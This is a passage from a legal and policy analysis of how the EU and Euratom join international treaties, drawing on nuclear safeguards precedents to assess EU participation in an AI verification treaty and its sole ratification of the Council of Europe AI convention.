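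The Court first held that the declaration had to be complete. When the Council approves accession without reservation, it must respect the convention's conditions, because otherwise Euratom would be in breach as soon as its accession took effect. The Court based this duty partly on the interests of the other parties, although in 1978 it had thought that outsiders did not need such details. It did not discuss the difference, but the texts explain it, since the convention on nuclear safety expressly asks for the extent of an organization's competence. Countries that want to know who is responsible for what can therefore write the requirement into the participation clause, and the Court will hold the EU institutions to it.

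On the substance, the Court refused to separate the protection of health from the safety of the source of radiation. Although the Euratom Treaty has no chapter on nuclear power plants, the Court found that Euratom's powers under the chapter on health and safety covered all the disputed articles that contain specific obligations.

| Article of the convention | Subject | Euratom power the Court relied on |
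|---|---|---|
| 7 | National rules, licensing and inspection | To require, by legislation, that member states run an authorisation system to protect health |
| 14 | Safety assessment and verification | To recommend common national rules and check radiation monitoring facilities |
| 16(1) and 16(3) | Emergency plans | To set basic standards for emergency measures |
| 17 | Choice of sites | To examine waste disposal plans that could contaminate another member state |
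| 18 and 19 | Design, construction and operation | To recommend common national rules |

Some of these powers are weak. For design, construction and operation, the Court found the Commission's power to make non-binding recommendations sufficient. It reasoned that parties can carry out their duties under the convention through non-binding measures as well as by law, so a power to recommend counts as competence in the field.

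In December 2002 the Court annulled the Council's statement of competence to the extent that it left out Articles 7, 14, 16(1), 16(3) and 17 to 19. The Court rejected the Commission's challenge to the omission of Articles 1 to 5, because Articles 1 to 3 contain only aims, definitions and scope, and the duties to implement and report in Articles 4 and 5 depend on the other articles.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 29 April 2004 amending Commission Decision 1999/819/Euratom* (2004) replaced the declaration from 1 May 2004, the day ten new members joined. Under the new version, Articles 1 to 5, 7 and 14 to 35 apply to Euratom, whose competence is "shared" with the member states in the fields covered by Articles 7 and 14 to 19. Other parties had therefore relied on an incomplete declaration for more than four years.

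The corrected declaration lists all the relevant articles, but it describes Euratom's competence as shared throughout and does not distinguish the power to set binding standards from the power to recommend. A government reading it would reasonably think that Euratom has as much power over reactor design as over emergency planning.

### What carries over to AI

An AI verification treaty would probably require its parties to keep records of something dangerous, inspect the companies that hold it and report to an international body, as Euratom already does for nuclear material. Euratom's founding treaty gives it this task and the inspectors to carry it out. The EU's founding treaties contain no corresponding duty to supervise computing power or AI models. The EU's authority over AI comes mainly from its power to harmonise the internal market, which is the main legal basis for the AI Act, its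 general law on AI.

The difference weakens Ruling 1/78 as a precedent. The Court held that member states could not join the convention alone because it affected powers that the Euratom Treaty had taken from them, including ownership of the material. The EU does not own AI chips or control their supply. To keep its member states from joining an AI treaty alone, it would have to rely on the ERTA rule, whose effect would depend on the wording of the treaty and of EU law at the time. The EU also has no equivalent of Article 103, so its member states have no general duty to show the Commission a draft agreement before they conclude it.

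Case C-29/99 is more encouraging for the EU. The Euratom Treaty had no chapter on power plants and gave Euratom no power to license them, yet the Court found that Euratom's powers to protect health gave it competence under every disputed article that set a specific obligation. By the same approach, the EU might not need a treaty article on AI if its existing powers cover the activities that an AI treaty regulates. But the judgment concerned shared competence, and all the member states were already parties to the convention, so while it helps to show that the EU could join an AI treaty, it gives much weaker support for the EU joining without its member states.

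Another part of the Euratom model carries over fairly well. Euratom's safeguards place duties directly on companies, and EU regulations can do the same for firms that develop AI or run data centres. The Commission would not have to rely on 27 governments to pass on each demand for records. EU legislation could also provide for inspectors, but later legislation could remove them. The powers of Euratom's inspectors are harder to remove because they come from the founding treaty, which the member states can change only by unanimous agreement.

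For the EU, this weakness would matter most before it joined. If the EU loosened its AI rules during negotiations, its claim to exclusive competence could shrink while other countries were still deciding whether to admit it. Once the EU had concluded the treaty, Article 216 would make it binding on EU institutions and member states, so the legislature could no longer lawfully repeal the inspection powers the treaty required.

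## The view that the organization and its members should join together

When a regional organization and its member states both join a treaty, other countries don't have to work out in advance which of them holds each power, because whichever holds it is bound by the treaty. The organization can make commitments about what it controls, such as inspections of companies, while the governments can do so for the powers they have kept, such as control over their armed forces' use of nuclear material. However, joining together takes time because every participant has to ratify the treaty separately. If a country outside the organization has a complaint, the organization and the member government may also each treat it as the other's responsibility.

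The main working example is a safeguards agreement that Euratom, seven of its member states and the IAEA signed in Brussels on 5 April 1973. The states were Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The agreement took effect in 1977 and now covers every EU member except France. Lawyers usually cite the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of* (1973) by its document number, INFCIRC/193.

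### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty made room for Euratom

Only states can be parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article III(4) allows its non-nuclear parties to make their inspection agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". After years of dispute over inspections, American and Soviet negotiators chose these words with Euratom in mind, although the treaty never mentions it.

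Euratom had its own inspectors, and in 1958 the United States agreed to supply it with enriched uranium without involving the IAEA. Its members wanted to keep foreign inspectors out, partly because they feared industrial espionage, according to a history by the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev (translation published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2017). A senior French official complained in 1964 that the IAEA's inspectors could come from "any country, like Russia". According to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, Euratom's non-nuclear members, with the European Commission's support, also wanted other countries to treat Euratom's safeguards as equal to the IAEA's. George Bunn, who negotiated for the United States, wrote in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006) that West Germany and Italy also doubted whether they wanted to give up the right to acquire nuclear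 weapons someday.

Euratom's members also had a legal argument, which the Americans took up. On 26 August 1967 William Foster, the head of the American delegation, told the Soviets that Euratom owned all the fissile material for peaceful uses in its member countries. National officials also could not inspect four Euratom facilities on their own soil without Euratom's consent. According to an official history of the talks declassified by the U.S. Department of State (2018), Foster concluded that the IAEA needed an agreement with Euratom if the Soviet Union wanted safeguards on these materials and sites. This is probably the best argument for joint membership made during the talks, because a promise from the governments alone would have covered material they did not own and buildings they could not freely enter.

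The compromise combined an American idea with a Soviet one. An official in Washington suggested that Euratom's inspectors could act like a company's bookkeepers, while the IAEA checked their work as an outside accountant would. Timerbaev suggested that states could accept IAEA safeguards "together with other states", so that Euratom's members could negotiate as a group. Neither delegation had permission to settle the matter, so, Bunn recalls, they wrote a draft together and each reported it to its own capital as the other's proposal. The declassified history records a "Soviet compromise" of 1 September 1967, which is probably the same text.

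West Germany and Italy still objected to the Soviet draft. The West German ambassador to NATO argued that Euratom was a supranational body, not a group of states, so the words "together with other States" did not allow it to make an agreement. His Italian colleague called the two-year deadline a "guillotine" because he thought IAEA inspections would begin automatically if the talks with Euratom had failed by then. Foster disagreed, pointing out that Euratom's members could start negotiating immediately and withhold ratification if the talks went badly. In October the American ambassador to the Community sent the Commission a note accepting the draft, on the ground that it would let Euratom's non-nuclear members negotiate collectively (Schaetzel (1967), in *Aide-Memoire to Commissioner Martino by Robert Schaetzel*).

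The members did roughly what Foster had described. When they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they declared that any inspection agreement would have to include Euratom and could not affect its rights and obligations or their own. They then put off ratifying until the IAEA worked out inspection standards they could accept. Bunn thought this gave them enough leverage to protect Euratom's position. As Hughes (1967) noted in *Intelligence Note from Thomas L. Hughes to the Acting Secretary*, the Soviets had insisted in the spring of 1967 that the article name only the IAEA. The final wording did so, but Euratom still got an inspection agreement.

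### Who promises what

The 1973 agreement gives some duties to the states, some to Euratom and some to both.

| Subject | Member states | Euratom |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on civil nuclear material (Articles 1 and 3) | Accept them | Applies its own and cooperates with the IAEA |
| Information on material and plants (Article 8) | No separate duty | Supplies it to the IAEA |
| Choice of IAEA inspectors (Article 9) | Consent | Consents, and may object to a name |
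| Visas and legal immunities for inspectors (Articles 10 and 86) | Grant them | No separate duty |
| Permitted military uses (Article 14) | Decide on the use and give assurances | Agrees with the IAEA when safeguards stop and resume |
| Working details (Article 39) | No separate duty | Agrees them with the IAEA |

In Article 1, the states make the promise that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of them, which is to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities within their territory, under their jurisdiction or under their control anywhere. In Article 3(a), Euratom promises only to cooperate with the IAEA, when applying its own safeguards, to establish that nobody diverts the material to nuclear explosives. Euratom does not promise that its members will never build a bomb, which it could not ensure.

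The IAEA's duties are harder to reconcile, because the agreement requires it both to check Euratom's system and to rely on it. Under Article 3(b), the IAEA must verify the system's findings, including through "independent measurements and observations". The same paragraph requires it to take due account of the system's effectiveness, and Article 31 requires it to make "full use" of the system. An equally binding Protocol of 25 articles, attached to the agreement, sets out how much the IAEA should check and how much it should rely on Euratom.

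Both Euratom and the states must consent before the IAEA can appoint an inspector. If Euratom objects to a candidate, the IAEA proposes someone else. If Euratom's repeated refusals would impede inspections, the IAEA's head can take the matter to its 35-state Board of Governors.

Article 14 covers military uses that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not ban, such as submarine reactors, as opposed to nuclear explosives. If a state wants to take material out of safeguards for a permitted military use, it and Euratom must both inform the IAEA. The state must make clear that the use breaks no earlier promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes and that the material will not be used in explosives. Euratom and the IAEA then arrange when safeguards will stop and restart. The IAEA learns the total quantity and composition of the material, but it has no say over the military activity and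 no right to classified information about it.

This division of work suits an organization that has no armed forces. The government is responsible for the military side, while Euratom tracks the nuclear material that leaves the civil side or returns to it. An AI verification treaty could divide the work in a similar way if governments insisted on excluding some military computing from inspection, although a change in a data centre's use is much harder to detect than a movement of uranium.

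The working details are in separate documents, the Subsidiary Arrangements, which Euratom and the IAEA can change between themselves without amending the agreement or needing national parliaments to ratify the change. An AI treaty could put its technical thresholds in similar documents.

### How a fuel plant reports

Suppose a German factory makes reactor fuel from uranium enriched to 4%. Euratom and the IAEA have examined its design together and divided the factory into "material balance areas", zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and take inventory of what is inside. The operator must keep its records for at least five years.

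When a delivery arrives, the operator records the weight, enrichment and origin of each batch and reports them to the Commission, which acts for Euratom. The Commission collects the reports of all operators, keeps central accounts and checks the figures. Each month it reports every inventory change to the IAEA. The IAEA enters the changes in its own inventory and twice a year sends Euratom a statement of the recorded inventory for each area. The procedure does not require the reports to go through the German government.

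The operator also counts the material physically in the plant from time to time. Suppose the plant began the period with 100 tonnes of uranium, received 60 and shipped 58, so the books show 102 tonnes. If the count finds 101.98 tonnes, 20 kilograms are "material unaccounted for". Measurement errors can cause small differences like this, so the IAEA states the missing amount with the limits of accuracy. If an unusual incident suggests a loss above an agreed limit, Euratom must send a special report without delay.

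Inspectors then compare the reports with the plant's records and with the uranium. The agreement caps the IAEA's routine inspections with a formula based on "effective kilograms", a unit that counts material more heavily the closer it is to weapons grade. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. If the German plant processes 500 tonnes of 4% enriched uranium a year, that is 500,000 × 0.04², or 800 effective kilograms. The cap for a plant of this type is 100 inspector-days a year plus 0.4 days for each effective kilogram, which gives 420 days. For a plant that handles plutonium, the cap is 30√E days, where E is the number of effective kilograms, or 450 days, whichever is greater. With 800 effective kilograms, that would be about 849 days, roughly twice the cap for the German plant.

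These are maximums. The IAEA must keep the actual number as low as it can while still doing its job, and it sets the number based partly on how well Euratom's safeguards work. It considers whether the plant's operators are independent of Euratom's safeguards system, whether Euratom's reports arrive promptly, and whether they agree with the IAEA's own checks. Euratom has a practical reason to do the work well, because its members' companies then receive fewer visits. The IAEA would normally give the German plant a week's notice, but it can carry out some of its routine inspections without notice.

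### Whether Europe inspects itself

The standing objection to all this, that it lets allies inspect one another, is older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sterling Cole, the first director general of the IAEA, fought a long campaign in the late 1950s against Euratom's right to apply its own safeguards. He thought this right undermined the IAEA's central task and would lead other regions to demand the same, perhaps starting with a "Latinatom". According to Timerbaev, the US Atomic Energy Commission and members of Congress shared this fear for the IAEA when they reluctantly accepted the 1958 supply agreement.

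The Soviet Union's objection was mainly about West Germany, as the head of its delegation to the IAEA told Glenn Seaborg, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, in September 1966. By December Seaborg had the impression that the Soviet Union would accept compulsory inspections if it was exempt and the treaty did not treat Euratom as the IAEA's equal. The second condition makes sense if the Soviet Union worried that West Germany's partners in Euratom might overlook violations.

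There is some evidence that Euratom is willing to punish companies. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication from the Commission to the Council* (2006) lists five decisions from 1990 to 1997 under Article 83, the Euratom Treaty's article on penalties. They concerned fuel plants at Lingen in Germany and Juzbado in Spain, the British nuclear site at Dounreay, an engineering school in Madrid and a British tungsten company. But these were all operators, and the Soviet Union was worried about a government that wanted a bomb and other governments that might prefer not to know. The penalties provide little evidence about how Euratom would handle that situation.

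The Protocol of 1973 only partly supports the usual reply that the IAEA checks for itself. Under the Protocol, the IAEA's inspectors work by observing Euratom's inspectors whenever this is enough for a routine inspection. They can do other work if the two organizations have agreed on it in advance, or if it is essential, urgent and could not have been foreseen. Samples for the IAEA normally come from the same randomly chosen batches as Euratom's. The agreed estimates of inspection effort also serve as a maximum in normal conditions.

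Other parts of the Protocol help the IAEA. Euratom has to tell it beforehand what items an inspection will cover, so that the IAEA can choose statistically which inspections to attend. Euratom must hand over its inspectors' working papers for inspections the IAEA attended and its inspection reports for those it did not. The ceiling on inspections depends on Euratom continuing to report and inspect as agreed. If the IAEA thinks Euratom has stopped doing so, a joint Liaison Committee must meet as soon as possible and can propose a change in the amount of inspection.

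In April 1992 the IAEA and the Commission revised the system under the New Partnership Approach. Its best-known rule, "one job, one person", ended the practice of assigning a second inspector to a task that one could do for both organizations. The two also agreed to share equipment, laboratory work and training, but each still had to reach its own conclusions. The effect on independence is mixed. An IAEA inspector who no longer watches a task has to trust that a Euratom colleague did it properly, but inspectors who spend less time watching can do more of the important measurements themselves.

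This reliance has since grown. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency developed one of its programs for reviewing inspection data jointly with the European Commission, and that in the year to June 2025 it approved the program for more than 20 additional facilities. The Commission also belongs to the network of laboratories that analyse the IAEA's samples, and is working with the IAEA to build a near-real-time monitoring system for Finland's underground store for spent fuel. Shared tools save money, but a flaw in them could mislead both sets of inspectors. An international body for AI would run the same risk if it used monitoring software that the EU had helped to write, and it would need a way to test that software independently.

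Some dependence is unavoidable, however. The IAEA acknowledges in its report that its safeguards everywhere depend "to a large extent" on the accounting systems of states and regions. If Euratom did not exist, Germany would keep the accounts for German plants, as most countries do for their own. A regional inspectorate with staff from many countries is more independent of the government it inspects than a national one would be, so the charge of self-inspection applies more strongly to countries that keep their own accounts than to Euratom.

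The IAEA also assesses each state separately. For states that have given it the fullest access, it works out how the state could acquire material for a weapon and how long each route would take, then concentrates inspections on the shortest and most sensitive routes. Euratom's accounts feed into this analysis but do not replace it. On balance, the self-inspection objection was reasonable in 1967 and is fairly weak now. However, no government is publicly known to have tried to divert material under the agreement, so nobody has seen how Euratom would respond to an attempt.

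### The Additional Protocol

Euratom's accounts can show that declared material is missing, but they reveal much less about undeclared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. In response, the IAEA drew up a model Additional Protocol that gives it more information and access to more places. In a summary of its 2024 work, the IAEA says the protocol "significantly enhances" its ability to verify that all nuclear material stays in peaceful use (IAEA).

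Euratom and its non-nuclear members concluded their Additional Protocol with the IAEA in 1998, but it did not enter into force until 30 April 2004, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *EURATOM* (2015). The delay of almost six years came largely from joint membership, because the protocol could not take effect until Euratom and every state had notified the IAEA that their own procedures were complete. A group that wanted a joint AI treaty to start quickly would do better to let it take effect for each member state as that state ratified.

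The Additional Protocol also shows why the organization cannot always do the work alone. It requires information about factories that make nuclear equipment and about research that uses no nuclear material. Euratom's safeguards powers concern nuclear material, so the member states have to supply most of this information unless they ask the Commission to do it. Finding undeclared data centres under an AI treaty would probably also require national governments, with their police, customs and intelligence services.

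The extra access has reduced routine inspections in Europe. In January 2010 the IAEA and the Commission agreed on "integrated safeguards" for all non-nuclear EU states with significant nuclear activities. Where the IAEA is satisfied that a state has no undeclared material, it can inspect the declared material less often. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA reached that conclusion for 75 states in its report on 2025. It was still evaluating the evidence for another 63.

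### France and Britain

France could not join the 1973 agreement as a state because it had nuclear weapons. It also stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. During the treaty talks, its ambassador told the Americans that France would not object if other countries signed, but would not accept IAEA inspections of its own facilities, according to a telegram summarised in NonPro Archive's *Pages 69-70 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023). In September 1967, a Soviet delegate asked whether Euratom could sign anything without France. Bunn answered that this was for Euratom to decide. Euratom eventually signed for an area that included France, but only its members without nuclear weapons signed with it.

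Euratom's non-nuclear members and Japan objected to a treaty that required inspections only of countries without the bomb. In response, the nuclear powers voluntarily offered to open some of their civil plants. *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, from the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, recounts this history for the American offer. Britain's agreement dates from 1976 and France's from 1978. Euratom is a party to the French agreement and was a party to the British one until Britain left Euratom. Under these agreements, the government can exclude material from IAEA inspection for national security reasons, and the IAEA inspects only part of the rest.

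Euratom's own inspectors cover all civil material in France, so at many French plants they are the only international inspectors. Joint membership also accommodated the different positions of France and the other members under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Euratom could make one agreement alongside France and another alongside the rest. The drafters of an AI treaty could also use separate agreements if the treaty set different duties for countries with and without the most advanced AI developers.

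### A party to the agreement but not a member of the IAEA

Euratom can sign agreements with the IAEA but cannot join it, because Article IV of the IAEA's Statute admits only states. Euratom has been an observer since 1975. It has no seat on the Board of Governors, which approves safeguards agreements, including Euratom's.

In March 2006 the Commission proposed seeking a higher status for Euratom at the IAEA. It drafted the main points of a letter to the IAEA's director general, complaining that Euratom "regularly encounters difficulties" when it tries to take part in work that falls within its powers. The obstacle was that the IAEA's Statute would have had to be amended. Only a member can propose an amendment, so an EU government would have had to do so on Euratom's behalf. Two-thirds of the states voting at the General Conference would have had to approve it, and then two-thirds of all members,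 or 92 of the 138 the IAEA had in November 2004, would have had to ratify it.

Only states can still be members under the IAEA Statute. Euratom can address the General Conference in its own name, as Euratom (2025) did when it described its nuclear assistance to Ukraine, but it cannot vote. Governments speak for the EU on the Board. In June 2026, nine countries outside the EU, including Norway and Ukraine, aligned themselves with the EU's statement on safeguards.

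It is debatable how much this has hurt Euratom. Eleven of the 35 states on the Board in 2003–04 either belonged to the EU or joined it in May 2004, so Euratom's interests were represented. The 1973 agreement also lets Euratom take part when the Board discusses questions about interpreting or applying the agreement. Still, those who draft an AI treaty should note that an organization can be a party to a treaty without being a member of the inspecting body. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every party is also a member of the inspecting body, so a treaty on that model would have to settle both questions at once.

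### Argentina, Brazil and ABACC

In the other example of joint membership, the states first created a new organization. Argentina and Brazil had long been rivals, and both had developed uranium enrichment at plants that the IAEA did not inspect. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, to verify this. In December the two states, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement (INFCIRC/435), which took effect in March 1994. Neither country was then a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not need Article III(4) to act jointly.

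The text follows Euratom's closely. The two states accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, ABACC applies its own safeguards and cooperates with the IAEA, and the IAEA verifies ABACC's findings with its own measurements. But ABACC is much weaker than Euratom. It has no court and cannot penalize companies, and a commission with two members from each country governs it. Ozga (2001), in a doctoral thesis on nuclear controls, observed that states negotiating regional systems tended to drop measures that would have improved control in order to protect their sovereignty, a description that fits ABACC fairly well.

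ABACC's inspections nevertheless answer the self-inspection objection better than Euratom's do. Brazilian inspectors go to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors go to Brazilian ones, so each country's material is checked by people whose own government has reason to be suspicious. Cole had warned of a "Latinatom", and ABACC is more or less what he had in mind, but it didn't keep the IAEA out. The agreements that created a role for ABACC also opened all civil nuclear material in both countries to the IAEA for the first time.

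The IAEA now deals with ABACC much as it deals with the Commission. Both use the IAEA's online portal for accounting reports, which 127 states were also using by June 2025. The IAEA is in talks with both about closer cooperation. It has also been running tests in three states of a uranium sampling method named after ABACC.

The South American system has gaps. Neither Argentina nor Brazil had an Additional Protocol in force in mid-2025, so the IAEA had less access there than in the EU. Brazil is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine, and the 1991 agreement leaves the special procedures for the fuel for such vessels to a later arrangement with the IAEA. In its June 2026 statement, the EU noted that the IAEA was still consulting countries with plans for naval reactors. ABACC will have to help apply whatever arrangement Brazil and the IAEA agree on, as Euratom would under Article 14.

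ABACC shows that an organization can be a party to a safeguards agreement without the lawmaking powers of Euratom or the EU. It needed legal personality, inspectors and a defined task, which Argentina and Brazil gave it within a few months. The IAEA could accept such a weak partner because both countries also signed the agreement and remained bound by its basic promise. If the EU joined an AI treaty alongside its member states, other countries could likewise accept some uncertainty about the EU's powers, because the member states would also have promised whatever the EU could not deliver.

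## The view that the EU should join alone

The third view is that the EU should sign a treaty alone, without its member governments. Article 216 would still bind those governments to the treaty, and EU law would then set the obligations of their authorities and companies.

One advantage of the EU joining alone is speed, because Europe needs one ratification instead of 28. The Council usually approves it by qualified majority, so one reluctant government can't hold up the rest. Joining alone also avoids a situation where only some member states have accepted the treaty. In return, governments give up some independence. Woods and Peers (2014), two scholars of EU law, point out that under exclusive competence, member states usually lose their veto in the Council as well as their right to sign.

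The Commission and the Council put this view into practice with the AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI.

### What the AI convention requires

A Council of Europe committee drafted the convention between June 2022 and March 2024. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the Commission negotiated for the EU, and the delegation included staff from the EU's fundamental rights agency and its data protection supervisor.

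The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce the full text of the convention, which is meant to make the development and use of AI "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Each party must apply the convention to AI systems run by public authorities or by companies acting for them. It must also address the risks from other companies' AI systems, but may choose whether to apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures".

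Most of the duties are general. Parties must protect privacy and equality, assess the risks of AI systems before and during their use, and consider whether to ban some uses. If a system significantly affects someone's human rights, that person must be able to complain and get enough information to contest the decision. The usual wording, that a party "shall adopt or maintain measures", lets each party choose the measures.

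The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention has no inspectorate. Each party sets up its own oversight body and reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The Conference can recommend how to interpret the text. Parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, hoped that the reports, peer pressure and the Conference's interpretations would bring progress over time. The EU could therefore join without admitting foreign inspectors, and joining committed it to little that its own law did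 not already require. This made the convention an easy first case for the EU to join alone.

The participation clause was also simple. It opens the convention to Council of Europe members, the other states that helped draft it, and "the European Union" by name. Only states can accede later, so no other regional organization can join, as it could under an REIO clause.

### From signature to ratification

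The Council authorised signature on 28 August 2024 by written procedure, in which governments vote without meeting. Twenty-four delegations voted in favour and three abstained, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024). France attached a statement about the EU's voting rights, and Portugal attached one disputing that the EU's competence was exclusive. The Commission objected to the decision's article on signing. It argued that the Court had ruled in April 2024 that signing agreements outside foreign and security policy is the Commission's job, so the Council had no right to set rules for it.

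The EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the same day as nine countries, including the United States and Britain. The Commission proposed on 3 June 2025 that the EU conclude it. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The vote was 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

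Two nationalist right groups, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations, cast 81 of the 101 votes against, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Every participating member of the four centrist and green groups voted in favour. But members were voting on the convention as a whole, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought about the EU joining alone.

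The Council of the EU adopted its decision on 21 April 2026. The EU ratified on 15 May, at a meeting of Council of Europe ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe (2026)). Ratification came 20 months after signature, compared with nearly four and a half years for the Marrakesh Treaty.

### How the Council reached "only the Union"

EU acts open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the act. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), recitals 3 and 5 contain the argument for joining alone. It has five steps:

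1. The AI Act sets common rules for selling and using AI systems in the EU, "generally based on full harmonisation". Member states therefore can't usually add stricter rules of their own on the same points.
2. The convention covers the same people, activities and duties as the AI Act "to a large extent", and other EU laws fill some of the gaps.
3. Concluding the convention may therefore affect common EU rules or alter their scope, which is the ERTA rule in Article 3(2).
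4. The EU therefore has exclusive competence to conclude it.
5. "Consequently, only the Union should become a party to the Convention."

The other EU laws in the second step include two anti-discrimination directives, the data protection regulation, the Digital Services Act (which regulates online platforms), a regulation on political advertising, and the rules on liability for defective products.

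The last step is less automatic than "consequently" makes it sound. Exclusive competence stops member states from joining on their own initiative, but the EU can empower them to join, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty. The same decision keeps that option open: if the EU fails to get 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the Commission is to propose that the member states accede too. The Council could legally have chosen joint membership from the start, but it preferred that the EU join alone.

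### The legal basis

The EU also had to say which of its internal powers it was using, and it chose Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, its power to harmonise the internal market. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) accepts that the choice depends primarily on an agreement's own purpose and content. It then reasons mainly from the AI Act, on the grounds that the Act and the convention have the same aims and scope, that the Act will carry out the convention inside the EU, and that the Act's primary legal basis is Article 114.

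This is a slightly awkward fit because the convention protects human rights and, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. The reasoning that kept the Marrakesh Treaty out of trade policy could also support the argument that the AI convention's purpose is to protect people, whatever its effect on the market.

A mistake about the legal basis wouldn't necessarily undo the EU's exclusive competence, because the ERTA rule depends on the convention's effect on EU rules. But the choice did affect the voting rules. Article 114 allows a qualified majority in the Council and requires the Parliament's consent, whereas EU laws against discrimination generally need unanimity in the Council. If the Council had treated equality as a separate main purpose of the convention, every government might have had a veto.

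### The EU's two declarations

The EU attached two declarations when it ratified the convention. In the first, it undertakes to use the AI Act to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU. Norway made the same choice for its companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. PACE's committee had regretted that the draft treated companies more lightly than public bodies, and had wanted all member states to accept the full set of duties for both, as the EU did.

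The second declaration concerns territory. The convention applies wherever the EU's founding treaties apply, "with regard to the competence of the Union".

Neither of the EU's declarations is a declaration of competence. The convention does not ask for one, although it asks the EU, like any other party, to explain how it will deal with companies. Other countries can learn from the declarations that the AI Act is the main instrument, but not which duties fall to the Commission and which to national authorities such as the Spanish police. If the EU holds exclusive competence over the whole convention, outsiders need a declaration of competence less than they did with Euratom's nuclear conventions. The omission would matter more if the claim to exclusive competence proved wrong.

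### Whether a large overlap is enough

The argument depends most on its second step. The AI Act and the convention plainly overlap, but not completely, and the EU claims exclusive power over the entire treaty. The Court has accepted similar claims at least three times since 2014, against the wishes of many governments.

The closest precedent is Case C-114/12, *European Commission v Council of European Union* (CJEU, 2014), because it also concerned a Council of Europe convention, in that case a planned treaty to protect broadcasters' rights. The Council of the EU had authorised both the Commission and the member states to negotiate it, and the Commission sued for the sole right to negotiate.

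The Council and five governments (Britain, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland) replied that even a significant overlap was not enough. Some added that the governments that wrote the ERTA rule into the founding treaties had deliberately left out the looser test of an area "already largely covered" by EU rules. They also listed things the new treaty might contain that EU law did not, such as criminal penalties and protection for signals before broadcast.

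The Court rejected the historical argument. Article 3(2) repeats the wording of the ERTA judgment, so the judges read it together with the later cases that had developed the looser test, under which the EU rules and the treaty did not have to cover exactly the same matters. IPPT's *Annulment decision of the Council of the EU* (2014) records that the Court found that the talks concerned an area that EU rules covered to a large extent, and that the joint authorisation was therefore unlawful.

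The judgment also limited claims of exclusive competence by requiring whoever makes one to prove it by comparing the treaty with EU law, although the relevant EU rules may be spread over several acts. The judges left in place an exception from a 1993 opinion, under which the EU's competence is not exclusive if both the EU rules and the treaty set only minimum standards. A state can then comply with both by meeting the higher standard.

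A month later, in Opinion 1/13, the CJEU found that a large overlap with EU rules can give the EU power over a whole treaty. The case concerned the 1980 Hague convention on child abduction, under which countries return children whom a parent has wrongly taken abroad. When a new country joins, each existing party decides whether to accept it. EU member states had deposited more than 300 such acceptances on their own since 2004. The Commission argued that this power had passed to the EU. Nineteen governments opposed this argument, and only Italy supported it.

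The Court first compared the Hague convention with the EU's regulation on the same subject. It found that the regulation covered the convention's two procedures to a large extent, and concluded that "the whole of the Convention must be regarded as covered". It then asked whether separate decisions by member states could harm the EU rules. It considered an abduction case involving two member states and an outside country that only one of the two had accepted. The two members' authorities would have different obligations, and the EU regulation would no longer apply uniformly.

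Beaumont, in *Opinion on Child Abduction Judicial Activism by the CJEU*, called this "mere assertion". He complained that the Court demanded a comprehensive and detailed analysis, then offered no evidence of how accepting new countries could affect the regulation. The example of the three countries does provide an explanation, but a hypothetical one. The Court did not say how often such cases arise or whether any of the 300 acceptances had caused trouble. The standard of proof seems lower in practice than the Court's formula implies.

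The third ruling, Opinion 3/15 on the Marrakesh Treaty, clarified the exception for minimum standards. The CJEU distinguished minimum standards from the partial harmonisation in the EU's copyright directive, which did not stop the EU's competence from being exclusive. According to Solicitors Journal, minimum standards set a floor above which states may legislate as they like, while partial harmonisation still limits what states may do. Only minimum standards leave states free to join a treaty. Verellen (2017), in *Opinion 3/15 on the Marrakesh Treaty*, read the ruling as reaffirming the exception.

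The exception for minimum standards is probably the best argument against recital 5. The AI convention sets minimum standards, because Article 22 lets any party give people more protection than the convention requires. If the AI Act did the same, member states could join. For the most part it doesn't, which is why the first step in the Council's argument mentions full harmonisation. But the two anti-discrimination directives on the Council's list allow governments to go further, so on equality both the treaty and part of the EU law set minimum standards.

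The convention also imposes duties that the AI Act only partly covers. For example, parties must try to prevent AI from being used to undermine the separation of powers or the independence of judges. The AI Act has rules for certain systems used in courts and elections, but EU law does not harmonise how member states protect their constitutions.

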